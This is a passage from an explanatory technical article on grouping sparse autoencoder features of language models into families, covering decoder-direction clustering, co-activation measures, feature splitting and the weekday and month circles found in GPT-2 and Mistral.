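# Grouping sparse dictionary features into families and summarizing each family

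## What sparse dictionary features are and why they are grouped

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, or text in Arabic script. Dictionaries have thousands or millions of features, too many for anyone to read one at a time. Researchers therefore sort them into families, which are groups of features that are similar by some stated measure, and often have a language model write a name or short description for each family.

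The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its parts. Individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. If this is right, the parts to study are directions, and an SAE is a way to find them.

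### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, the activation vector $x$. The SAE takes one such vector at a time. Its first half, the encoder, computes a firing strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned set of weights for feature $i$, $c_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training drives nearly all of these strengths to zero on any given token, so the result is a sparse code: a very long list that is almost empty. A feature fires when its strength is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the features that fired:

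$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose three features fire on the word "fog": one for San Francisco at strength 6, one for weather at 3, and one for nouns that end a clause at 1. The reconstruction is then six times the first direction, plus three times the second, plus the third, plus $b$. These three strengths represent the thousands of numbers in the original vector.

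Training adjusts both halves together to keep two things small, the error of the reconstruction and the amount of firing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code. Some later dictionaries keep only the $k$ largest strengths, and others set every strength below a learned threshold to zero, but the encoder, the sparse code and the decoder are the same.

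The "≈" means that a dictionary only approximately reconstructs the activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Grouping the features cannot recover what the dictionary leaves out.

### Three facts about a feature, and three ways to compare two

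Researchers can learn when a feature fires by running a large body of text through the model and recording how strongly the feature fires. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, number 31,164,353 in the largest Sonnet dictionary, fires most strongly on references to the bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. Researchers can read its decoder direction from the trained weights and use it to intervene on the model as well as to describe the feature. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

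The label is a short description of what the feature responds to, and a language model usually writes it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on public dictionaries for the Qwen models, describes the usual method, which is to collect passages on which the feature fires strongly, give them to a stronger language model, and ask what pattern they share. The label is therefore an interpretation, unlike the other two facts, which are measurements. Anthropic's team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a few features' descriptions fitted the text on which the features fired. The descriptions fitted well where the features fired strongly, and less well as the firing weakened. The team found it harder to measure whether a feature reliably fires on text that matches its description.

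Each of these facts yields an affinity, a number for how similar two features are. For decoder directions, the usual number is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues offer a reason why features with similar meanings would have similar directions. Several features might fire on periods in different contexts, and all of them would need to raise the odds of a space and a capital letter. Their directions would be similar because they have similar effects on the output.

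A second measure of affinity, computed from firing records, is based on co-activation, which means two features firing on the same token, passage or document. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. One score they computed from these counts was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

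A third way to group features is by their labels. A program can turn the labels into vectors and compare those, or a language model can read the labels and sort them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to group features with similar explanations.

The three measures can give different results. Base64 is a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, and one of the dictionaries in *Towards Monosemanticity* has a feature that responds mainly to letters in base64 text and another that responds mainly to digits. The two should look nearly unrelated by a count of shared tokens, because letters and digits appear in different tokens, but close by a count of shared passages.

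### The size of the problem

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Reading the whole dictionary at one minute per feature would take about 273 hours, or roughly seven working weeks. The dictionary covers one layer of a small model with two billion parameters.

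The Sonnet dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. About 65% of the features in the largest were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. Reviewing the remaining 12 million or so at a minute each would take one person about a hundred working years. Templeton and colleagues call exploring features at this scale an important open problem.

Public dictionaries have grown too, mostly in number. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on December 19. Its technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and dictionaries of up to a million features at four layers of each. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features for every layer of seven models. Its 27-billion-parameter model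 alone has more than five million features at a single sparsity setting (64 layers of 80,000 each). A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described another suite, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

### Feature splitting

Dictionary entries overlap in the concepts they stand for, which makes a long dictionary disorderly as well as tedious to read. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one "San Francisco" feature, the middle one has two in its place, and the largest has eleven, each more specific than the original and close to it in direction. Bricken and colleagues named this pattern "feature splitting", where a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of a smaller dictionary's single broad one.

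Splitting scatters a concept across the feature list. The Sonnet features are numbered arbitrarily, so the eleven San Francisco features could be anywhere among the 33 million, and finding one doesn't lead a reader to the other ten. Splitting also affects rankings. If retraining increased a model's focus on San Francisco, the change could be spread over eleven features, with each one changing too little to reach the top of a list sorted by size of change.

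*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting with a probe, a simple classifier that uses $k$ features to predict whether a word begins with a given letter. On Gemma Scope dictionaries, the probe for L improved markedly when it could use two features instead of one, which suggests that the dictionary had split "begins with L" between two features. The probe for N hardly improved. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

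More careful training will probably not remove the effect, because the training objective rewards it. Leask and colleagues give a toy case with three colors and three shapes. Six features, one for each color and one for each shape, can describe every combination, but two must fire for each object. With nine features, one for each pairing such as "blue square", only one has to fire, so the penalty on firing favors the nine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features scores better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two.

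In a related effect called absorption, the broad feature fails to fire on some inputs that match its label. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short". The paper treats absorption as a hidden form of splitting, with the broad feature reduced to "none of the other narrow ones". A reader who trusts the label "starts with S" will be wrong about where that feature fires, and nothing in the entry indicates the problem.

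Bricken and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with fewer features can serve as a "summary" of the model's features, and for some purposes it may, but a smaller dictionary can also lose information. Leask and colleagues moved features one by one from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there, while others improved it because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked entirely. Similarly, the two larger Sonnet dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Grouping the entries of a large dictionary keeps such features.

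There is also no definitive list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point, and each has some features with no match in the others. The exact way a concept splits is presumably due in part to chance in training. Showing that families are more stable than their members would require separate evidence.

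### From dictionary to families

Most work on feature families goes through some version of five steps.

1. Choose an affinity: direction, co-activation or label. This fixes what "similar" means, and everything later depends on it.
2. Group the features. One common tool is community detection, which treats features as points in a network and looks for sets whose members have stronger links to each other than to the rest.
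3. Summarize each family, usually by giving a language model the members' labels, or text on which they fire, and asking for a name or description.
4. Display the result, as a nested list or as a map. Many maps use UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbors near.
5. Test whether the families are real and whether they help. A grouping can beat a random one and still be of no use to the person looking at it.

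*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the first two steps. It measures affinity with normalized mutual information, which is how much knowing whether one feature fired on a text sample reveals about whether another did. The researchers kept the top 1% of feature pairs by this score, ran the Leiden community-detection algorithm on the resulting network, and discarded groups of fewer than four features, which left 814 families. The score, the 1% cutoff and the minimum of four are all debatable, and different choices would have produced different families.

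Most grouping methods in step 2 put each feature in exactly one family, which is awkward when a feature fits several. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that an "Einstein" feature breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so it could reasonably belong to three families.

### Family or single feature?

The practical question is whether someone inspecting a model is better off looking at families of features or at single features.

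Splitting is the main reason to group features into families. If San Francisco takes up eleven entries, the inspector wants to understand all eleven together. Yan and colleagues studied a language model learning the board game Diplomacy and found single features "often not interesting or actionable in isolation". Experts rated groups of features more helpful, but a second study, which tested whether people could use such findings, gave mixed results.

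The argument for examining single features is that a family name can hide the one member that matters. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the smallest dictionary has one base64 feature and the next size up has three. One of the three responds to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds to base64 strings that decode to readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. If they had read only the family summary "base64 text", they would have had no reason to investigate further. Bricken and colleagues suggest working from coarse features to fine ones, which would mean starting with the family and then checking its individual features.

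## Grouping features by decoder direction

Decoder directions are the cheapest basis for grouping, because nobody has to run text through the model to get them. The usual affinity is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Opposite directions score −1. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has activation vectors with 768 entries. Two random directions in that space almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far from what chance would produce.

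Near-parallel directions should have similar effects because later parts of the model read an activation largely through dot products with their own weights. If a component has weights $w$, a feature that fires at strength 1 changes the component's input by $w \cdot d$. For two features with directions of length 1, the changes differ by at most

$$|w \cdot d_i - w \cdot d_j| \le \|w\|\sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos(d_i, d_j))}$$

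At a cosine of 0.99 the bound is $0.14\,\|w\|$, so every component responds to the two features almost identically. A moderate cosine is only weak evidence that components respond to them similarly. At 0.5, a common cutoff for "similar", the bound is $\|w\|$, so a component could respond strongly to one feature and not at all to the other.

How a decoder direction affects the output also depends on its layer. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies Gemma 2's output weights directly to dictionary directions and tests whether they promote coherent sets of tokens. Almost none did in early layers, and the share rose with depth. Bricken and colleagues' explanation, that similar features push the output the same way, therefore fits late layers best. In early layers, any effect on the output that two parallel features share has to act through the layers that follow.

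### From similarities to families

Cosines compare pairs, and a clustering algorithm has to turn them into groups. Different algorithms can give very different families from the same cosines. Take four invented features in two dimensions, with directions at 0°, 35°, 75° and 110°, and suppose their labels are "rivers", "river banks", "banks" and "loans". Their cosines are:

| | rivers | river banks | banks | loans |
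|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivers | 1 | 0.82 | 0.26 | −0.34 |
| river banks | 0.82 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| banks | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.82 |
| loans | −0.34 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 1 |

The simplest algorithm links every pair of features whose cosine exceeds a threshold and calls each connected component of the resulting graph a family. At a threshold of 0.5, the example has three links (rivers to river banks, river banks to banks, and banks to loans), so all four features land in one family. That family includes both rivers and loans, even though they point in partly opposite directions. This problem is called chaining, where a series of reasonable links joins features with nothing in common. A threshold of 0.8 would break the chain in the right place here, but in a real dictionary it would also break up looser families that belong together.

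Agglomerative clustering starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The merges form a tree, which the user can cut at any height. Single linkage measures the closeness of two groups by their most similar pair, so it gives the same families as the thresholded graph, including those formed by chaining. Average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. It first joins rivers with river banks, and banks with loans. The mean cosine between those two groups is 0.24, so a cutoff of 0.5 keeps them as two sensible families.

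Spectral clustering uses the whole table of similarities. Let $W$ be the table, with no negative entries, and $D$ a diagonal matrix of its row sums. The algorithm finds the eigenvectors of $D - W$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which give similar numbers to strongly linked features. It then groups the features with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centers, using those numbers as coordinates. If the user asks for two families in the example, it also cuts between river banks and banks. The user has to choose the number of families in advance, though, and the algorithm puts every feature into one of them whether it belongs or not. The table also grows with the square of the number of features, reaching more than four billion entries for a dictionary of 65,536 features.

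McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, distinguish partitioning, which puts every point in a group, from clustering proper, which may leave points out. Their algorithm is a faster version of HDBSCAN, which looks for crowded regions and labels the rest as noise. It has five steps:

1. For each feature $a$, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, called the core distance $\kappa(a)$. With directions, the distance can be 1 minus the cosine.
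2. Replace the distance between any two features with $\max\{\kappa(a), \kappa(b), d(a,b)\}$. This moves a feature in a sparse region away from everything else, so a stray feature can no longer act as a bridge between two families.
3. Run single linkage on the new distances to get a tree.
4. Go down the tree from the top. Where a group splits and one piece has fewer than $m$ members, count those members as dropping out of the group, and do not start a new family for them.
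5. Score each remaining group by how long its members stay in it as the distance threshold shrinks. With $\lambda$ as 1 divided by the threshold, the score is the sum over members of $\lambda_{\text{leave}} - \lambda_{\text{enter}}$. Keep the set of non-overlapping groups with the highest total, and label everything else noise.

*A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains that the tree covers every possible threshold. The user therefore does not have to pick one threshold for the whole dictionary, and the same result can contain both tight and loose families.

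### How much a density method leaves out

In an informal experiment on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, HDBSCAN left most features outside any family. The team clustered the decoder directions of public dictionaries by cosine (some pipelines compress the directions with UMAP first). For the layer-by-layer maps, the team set $k$ and the minimum family size to 3, and a distance parameter to 0.3. HDBSCAN labeled more than 90% of the features in every Gemma layer as noise. GPT-2 did better, but its best layer had only about 35% of its features in families, and under some settings HDBSCAN labeled more than 90% of the last layer's features as noise.

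The families that did form were easy to interpret. One group of 17 features in GPT-2's first layer responded to compass words such as "northern" and "southern". A group of eight at layer 5 covered the days of the week plus "yesterday". Other groups shared a word but not a meaning. Five features fired on different uses of "side", and another group fired on "points" in the sense of percentages, scores or directions. Summarizing such a family as "the word 'side'" would be accurate but of little use to a reader looking for a concept.

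The team had hoped that the noise class would collect junk, such as features that fire only on the marker at the start of a text. The class held nine tenths of the dictionary, so it is no use as a junk filter, but isolated features may still be less trustworthy on average. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, changing only the random starting point. They called a feature stable if both other dictionaries had a match for it with a cosine of at least 0.7. They measured how crowded each feature's neighborhood was by averaging the feature's cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in its own dictionary.

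Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one is the more crowded about 82% of the time. The matches look genuine, since matched features fired on the same tokens (median correlation 0.90). HDBSCAN's noise class therefore probably contains a larger share of features that are accidents of training than its families do. But 64% of the features in the sparsest Pythia dictionaries were stable, a far larger share than HDBSCAN kept in any layer of the other two models. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that discarding the noise class also discards many real features.

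### Calendar circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

The best-known families found by direction consist of calendar features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for representations that need more than one dimension, which they call irreducible. A representation is reducible if some rotation makes its coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names, because it is then really two separate features. It is also reducible if it breaks into parts that never occur together, as with one direction per breed of dog, because it is then a mixture of simpler features.

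They also explained why clustering should find such structures. Suppose a model places the weekdays around a circle. A dictionary could cover the plane with two features, but both would have to fire on nearly every weekday. The penalty on firing favors many features spread around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbors on the circle have high cosines, so a thresholded graph links them all the way round. Chaining helps here because, with ten features evenly spaced on a flat circle, neighbors have a cosine of 0.81 but opposites have a cosine of −1, so only the chain puts the opposites in the same family.

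For GPT-2 Small, they used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 layer 7 features into 1,000 families. The dictionary for Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had 65,536 features, which was too many for spectral clustering. Instead, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbors, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected component as a family. This gave about 2,700 families of 2 to 1,000 features. They then ran text through each model and rebuilt the activations from one family at a time, skipping tokens on which none of that family's features fired. They viewed the rebuilt activations using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most.

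In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third PCA components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Two scores tested whether a flat cloud of points $f$ is irreducible:

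$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a; b) \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\ \Pr\big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\, r\big)$$

$S$ is the mutual information between the cloud's two coordinates $a$ and $b$, at whichever rotation makes it smallest. If $S$ is high, no rotation makes the coordinates independent. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points $f$ that fit inside a narrow band across the plane, defined by $|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon r$, where $r$ is the root mean square of $v \cdot f + c$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If $M_\epsilon$ is low, the points do not cluster along a line. Ranked by the two scores combined, the weekday family came 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores dropped the months to 105th. The scores narrowed the search, but the researchers still inspected about 500 GPT-2 families and 2,000 Mistral families by hand.

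To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10. In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month in the prompt, moved the point to where a different day or month would be, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token.

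Those circles came from the prompts, so they do not show that clustering finds anything the model uses. A further test used the plane that clustering had found at Mistral's layer 8. The effect was measured as the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the clustered plane gave −2.01, a little weaker than the −2.58 from a circle fitted to the prompts. At layer 6, the clustered plane from layer 8 still gave −2.32, while the fitted circle from layer 8 gave 0.03. This is only one family in one model, but it is good evidence that weights alone can lead to a structure the model computes with.

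The families this method finds depend on its threshold. Engels and colleagues found that a low threshold put nearly all the features in Mistral's dictionary into one family, while a high one left every feature ungrouped. The weekday family appeared across a fairly stable range in between. Grouping by direction can also miss curved families altogether, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found for known groups of color, weekday and temperature features.

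### How much of a family is repetition

If a dictionary covers a circle with many features, the family has more members than the circle has dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a penalty on total firing strength rewards these extra members. For example, suppose a plane has one feature along each axis, and a point lies at distance 1 from the center, halfway between the axes. To rebuild the point exactly, each feature must fire at 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A third feature along the diagonal could rebuild it alone at strength 1. Adding that feature lowers the training loss, even though the first two can already express everything it can. The proof does not cover dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

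Dalili and Mahdavi then measured the repetition in public GPT-2 and Mistral dictionaries. They grouped the decoder directions into families, using spectral clustering for GPT-2 and connected components at a cosine threshold of 0.5 for Mistral. For each family of more than three features, they divided the number of features by the number of PCA dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation among them. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. At the GPT-2 ratio, a family of eleven features varies mainly along about five dimensions, so a summary of it has fewer separate things to describe than the number of features suggests.

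The ratios overstate the repetition somewhat, because the 80% cutoff pushes them above 1 even without any repetition. A family of mutually perpendicular features would score between 1.25 and 1.5, depending on its size. Against that baseline, GPT-2's families are clearly redundant and Mistral's are only modestly so. Neither ratio supports replacing a family with a single feature.

In theory the problem could be much worse. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) simulated a dictionary of 100 million features in which one common curved shape could use ever more features. Nearly all the features went to that shape, and the dictionary represented only 3 million distinct things. The researchers could not tell whether real dictionaries behave this way. In their experiments, artificial shapes that also varied in distance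 from the center needed few features, and the calendar cones in GPT-2 vary in that way.

If families occupy a few shared dimensions, grouping features by those dimensions may make more sense than grouping them by pairwise cosine. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) did this for 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B using k-subspace clustering, which gives each family its own low-dimensional subspace and assigns each feature to the subspace it fits best. Levinson looked for families whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with corners, where a position inside the shape might represent the model's degrees of belief in several alternatives. Thirteen families passed the screening, compared with three from a random grouping with the same family sizes.

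Levinson worried that such a shape could be a side effect of several features covering different parts of a shared range, with no real blending between them. The test was whether position in the shape predicted the model's next token better than the best single member of the family did. It did for five of the thirteen families and none of the three random ones. In the other eight, the best single feature predicted at least as well as the whole family, so a family does not always carry more information than its members.

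Dalili and Mahdavi's own remedy is to build the families into training. Their autoencoder has small groups of directions that switch on together, with no penalty for using several directions inside a group. In Mistral, one group represented all the months in a complete ring. In GPT-2, a group of six directions identified which member of a family was present (which weekday, for instance) 86% of the time, compared with 69% for up to six features from the best ordinary dictionary. But a language model's descriptions predicted the activity of whole groups (83%) slightly less well than that of single features (86 to 88%). Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not cover several related values well.

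### Whether the arrangement itself needs explaining

In the June 2024 post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel, then at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that results like the weekday circle expose a gap in the theory behind sparse autoencoders. Mendel starts from the idea that someone who fully understands an activation space should be able to describe it well enough for a listener to build a working equivalent. Under the superposition hypothesis, that description would list the features and their meanings, and add the rule that activations are sums of feature directions. The exact directions would hardly matter, as long as they were nearly perpendicular.

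Mendel claims that this would fail even with a perfect dictionary and perfect labels. A listener who placed the weekday features at random would lose their order, and the copy would be less useful to a model. Giving the listener the decoder directions would fix the copy but would not count as an explanation, because nobody understands a huge table of numbers. As further evidence, Mendel notes that maps of feature directions show rich structure where the simple picture predicts a random arrangement, and that split features stay close to one another.

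Mendel left open what a better theory would look like. There might be only a collection of special cases, such as circles and tetrahedra. A general account of how features are placed might supplement superposition, perhaps starting from a tree of split features, although a tree does not explain a circle. Or a new theory might replace superposition and explain the clusters as a by-product. Mendel's analogy is a space in which distance measures difference in meaning, so a sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about boats and sentences about blue things. Clusters would be a consequence of how the space is organized, not its basic parts. On that view, a feature family is a useful summary of a region that may have no definite boundary.

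Most replies to the post accepted the gap but disputed its size. Mendel suspected that researchers had found circles because circles are easy to see, and that such structure is everywhere. One of the Engels paper's co-authors replied that most of the families they inspected were not obviously interesting. In Mistral, only the days of the week and the months clearly were, out of about 2,000 families, though the co-author said the method or the dictionaries might be the reason. That count is the best evidence against assuming that a typical family has a meaningful shape.

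Another objection was to the concession in Mendel's post that a more sophisticated believer in superposition might also specify the correlations between features. The similarities between all pairs of directions determine the whole arrangement except for an overall rotation, so a list of them would already contain the circles. In a later review, Scherlis said this concession undermined the post's argument, but agreed with its main point that the cosines between features are full of meaning, which they should not be if features overlap only for lack of room. Grouping features by direction depends on these cosines being meaningful.

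Joseph Bloom, who trained the GPT-2 dictionaries that Engels and colleagues used, thought a tree could describe the large-scale arrangement while circles described local detail. He also rechecked the weekday family using only its decoder directions. The days appeared in the right order, but the pattern was much harder to see than in the rebuilt activations, which also reflect how strongly each feature fires. Several of the features fired on more than one day, at different strengths, and Bloom concluded that co-occurrence may matter a lot in some parts of the space.

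## Grouping features that fire together

A decoder direction describes what a feature adds to the activation vector, but not when. Two features with perpendicular directions can fire on exactly the same words, and Bloom's check of the weekday family suggested that such patterns matter. To use them, researchers run text through the model and record which features fire where. They then must decide what counts as firing, how close together two firings must be, and which formula to use to convert the counts into an affinity.

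### When a feature counts as on

Strictly, a feature fires whenever its strength is above zero, but some studies of co-activation set a higher threshold to reduce noise. Li and colleagues counted a feature as firing only above a strength of 1, while Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, used 1.5 for GPT-2 Small. Labels fit weak firings worse than strong ones, so a higher threshold also removes the firings that a family summary would describe worst.

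A single threshold for the whole dictionary is crude because features differ in scale. A feature that never fires above 1.4 would drop out of the GPT-2 study, while one that usually fires at 40 would keep nearly all its firings. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) set a separate threshold for each feature, based on how strongly it usually fires in the text under study. If a dictionary keeps only the $k$ largest strengths on each token, a simpler rule is to count those $k$ features as on. A feature can then count as off because others fired more strongly, even if its own strength has not changed.

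### How the window changes the meaning of a family

The window is the stretch of text within which two features count as firing together. With a window of one token, they must fire on the same token. For example, features for Friday, names of days and capitalized words might all fire on the word "Friday". Families built this way collect different aspects of one idea. The features for Monday and Tuesday would have no direct link, because no token is both.

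With a window of 256 tokens, the Monday and Tuesday features would both fire in a bus timetable, along with features for clock times, place names and table formatting. The features in that family have little in common except the kind of text they fire on, so "timetables" would be a better summary than "days of the week". One of the lobes that Li and colleagues found with 256-token blocks covers code and mathematics. With whole documents as windows, families move further toward genres.

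A longer window also makes every feature look more frequent. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, scattered at random, it will be on in about 92% of 256-token blocks. Real firings bunch together, so the true share is lower, but a longer window still raises it. Once most features are on in most windows, their firing records are of little use for deciding which ones belong together.

Winnicki and colleagues' results show this loss. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries to record which features were on in each sentence of a biology textbook. They counted a feature as on in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was on in any sentence there. For each window size, they built a graph linking features that tended to be on together and measured the share of total link weight that joined features from the same chapter. This share was 87% for sentences, 81% for paragraphs, 58% for subchapters and 23%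 for chapters. They had used chapter information to choose the features, which probably raised all four figures. But every graph had the same features, so the decline comes from the change in window size.

### Measures of co-activation

Suppose that, out of 1,000 blocks of text, feature A is on in 100, feature B is on in 80, and both are on in 40. If the features were unrelated, both would be on in about 8 blocks, so they fire together five times as often as expected by chance.

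In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of windows, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of windows in which features A and B are on, $n_{AB}$ is the number in which both are on, and $n_0$ is the number in which neither is. The last three columns give the score for the example, for two unrelated features with the same frequencies, and for two that are never on together.

| Measure | Formula | Both on in 40 | Both on in 8 (chance) | Never both on |
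|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $n_{AB} / (n_A + n_B - n_{AB})$ | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dice | $2n_{AB} / (n_A + n_B)$ | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Overlap | $n_{AB} / \min(n_A, n_B)$ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Simple matching | $(n_{AB} + n_0) / N$ | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Phi coefficient | $\dfrac{N n_{AB} - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A n_B (N - n_A)(N - n_B)}}$ | 0.39 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Pointwise mutual information | $\log_2 \dfrac{N n_{AB}}{n_A n_B}$ | 2.32 | 0 | −∞ |
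| Normalized mutual information | $I / \sqrt{H_A H_B}$ | 0.16 | 0 | 0.03 |

The Jaccard similarity of two features is the number of blocks in which both are on divided by the number in which at least one is on. The Dice coefficient has different values but ranks pairs in the same order, so a graph of the top 1% of pairs is the same under either measure. The overlap coefficient is the share of the rarer feature's blocks in which the other feature is also on, so it equals 1 whenever a narrow feature fires only alongside a broad one.

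Simple matching is nearly useless for sparse features. It counts the 860 blocks where neither feature is on as agreement, so even two features that never fire together score 0.82.

The other three measures compare the counts with what chance would produce. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of the observed number of shared blocks divided by the expected number, here $\log_2 5$. It gives very high scores to rare features. Two features that each fire in only one block score 9.97 if it is the same block, while two that fire in the same 100 blocks score only 3.32. A study that uses PMI therefore needs some way to discard coincidences among rare features.

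Normalized mutual information, the score behind the 814 families in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, uses all four combinations of on and off. The mutual information is

$$I = H_A + H_B - H_{AB}$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the entropies of the two features, which measure how uncertain each one's state is. For a feature that is on in a share $p$ of windows, the entropy is $-p \log p - (1-p) \log (1-p)$. $H_{AB}$ is the entropy of the pair, the sum of $-p \log p$ over the four combinations, with $p$ as each combination's share of windows. If the features are unrelated, $H_{AB}$ equals $H_A + H_B$ and the score is zero. The score has no sign. Two features that are each on in half the windows and never coincide score 1, the same as two that always coincide, while phi would be −1.

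That perfect score depends on the features being common. In the table's last column, A and B never share a block, although chance predicts eight. Unrelated features with these frequencies would share no blocks less than once in 5,000 tries, so the exclusion is almost certainly real. Yet phi is only −0.10 and normalized mutual information only 0.03. For two features that never coincide, phi is

$$\phi = -\sqrt{\frac{p_A\, p_B}{(1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)}}$$

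where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of windows in which each is on. With both at 1%, phi is −0.01. Rare features that exclude each other are therefore almost indistinguishable from unrelated ones.

Grouping features by how often they fire together has a serious weakness for repairing feature splitting, because the narrow features may each fire on a different part of the concept and never on the same token. Token-by-token counts then give them no direct link, even if their decoder directions are close. They can join the same family only through another feature that fires alongside each of them.

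### From affinities to families

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so the next step is to discard most of them. Keeping the top 1%, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* did, would leave about 1.3 million links, an average of 164 per feature. A global cutoff like this can leave many features with no links. Winnicki and colleagues instead kept each feature's strongest neighbors, which gives every feature some links, however weak.

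Taking the graph's connected components as families brings back the chaining problem, so many researchers use community detection instead. The usual score is modularity, which compares the links inside each family with the number that its members' link counts would predict:

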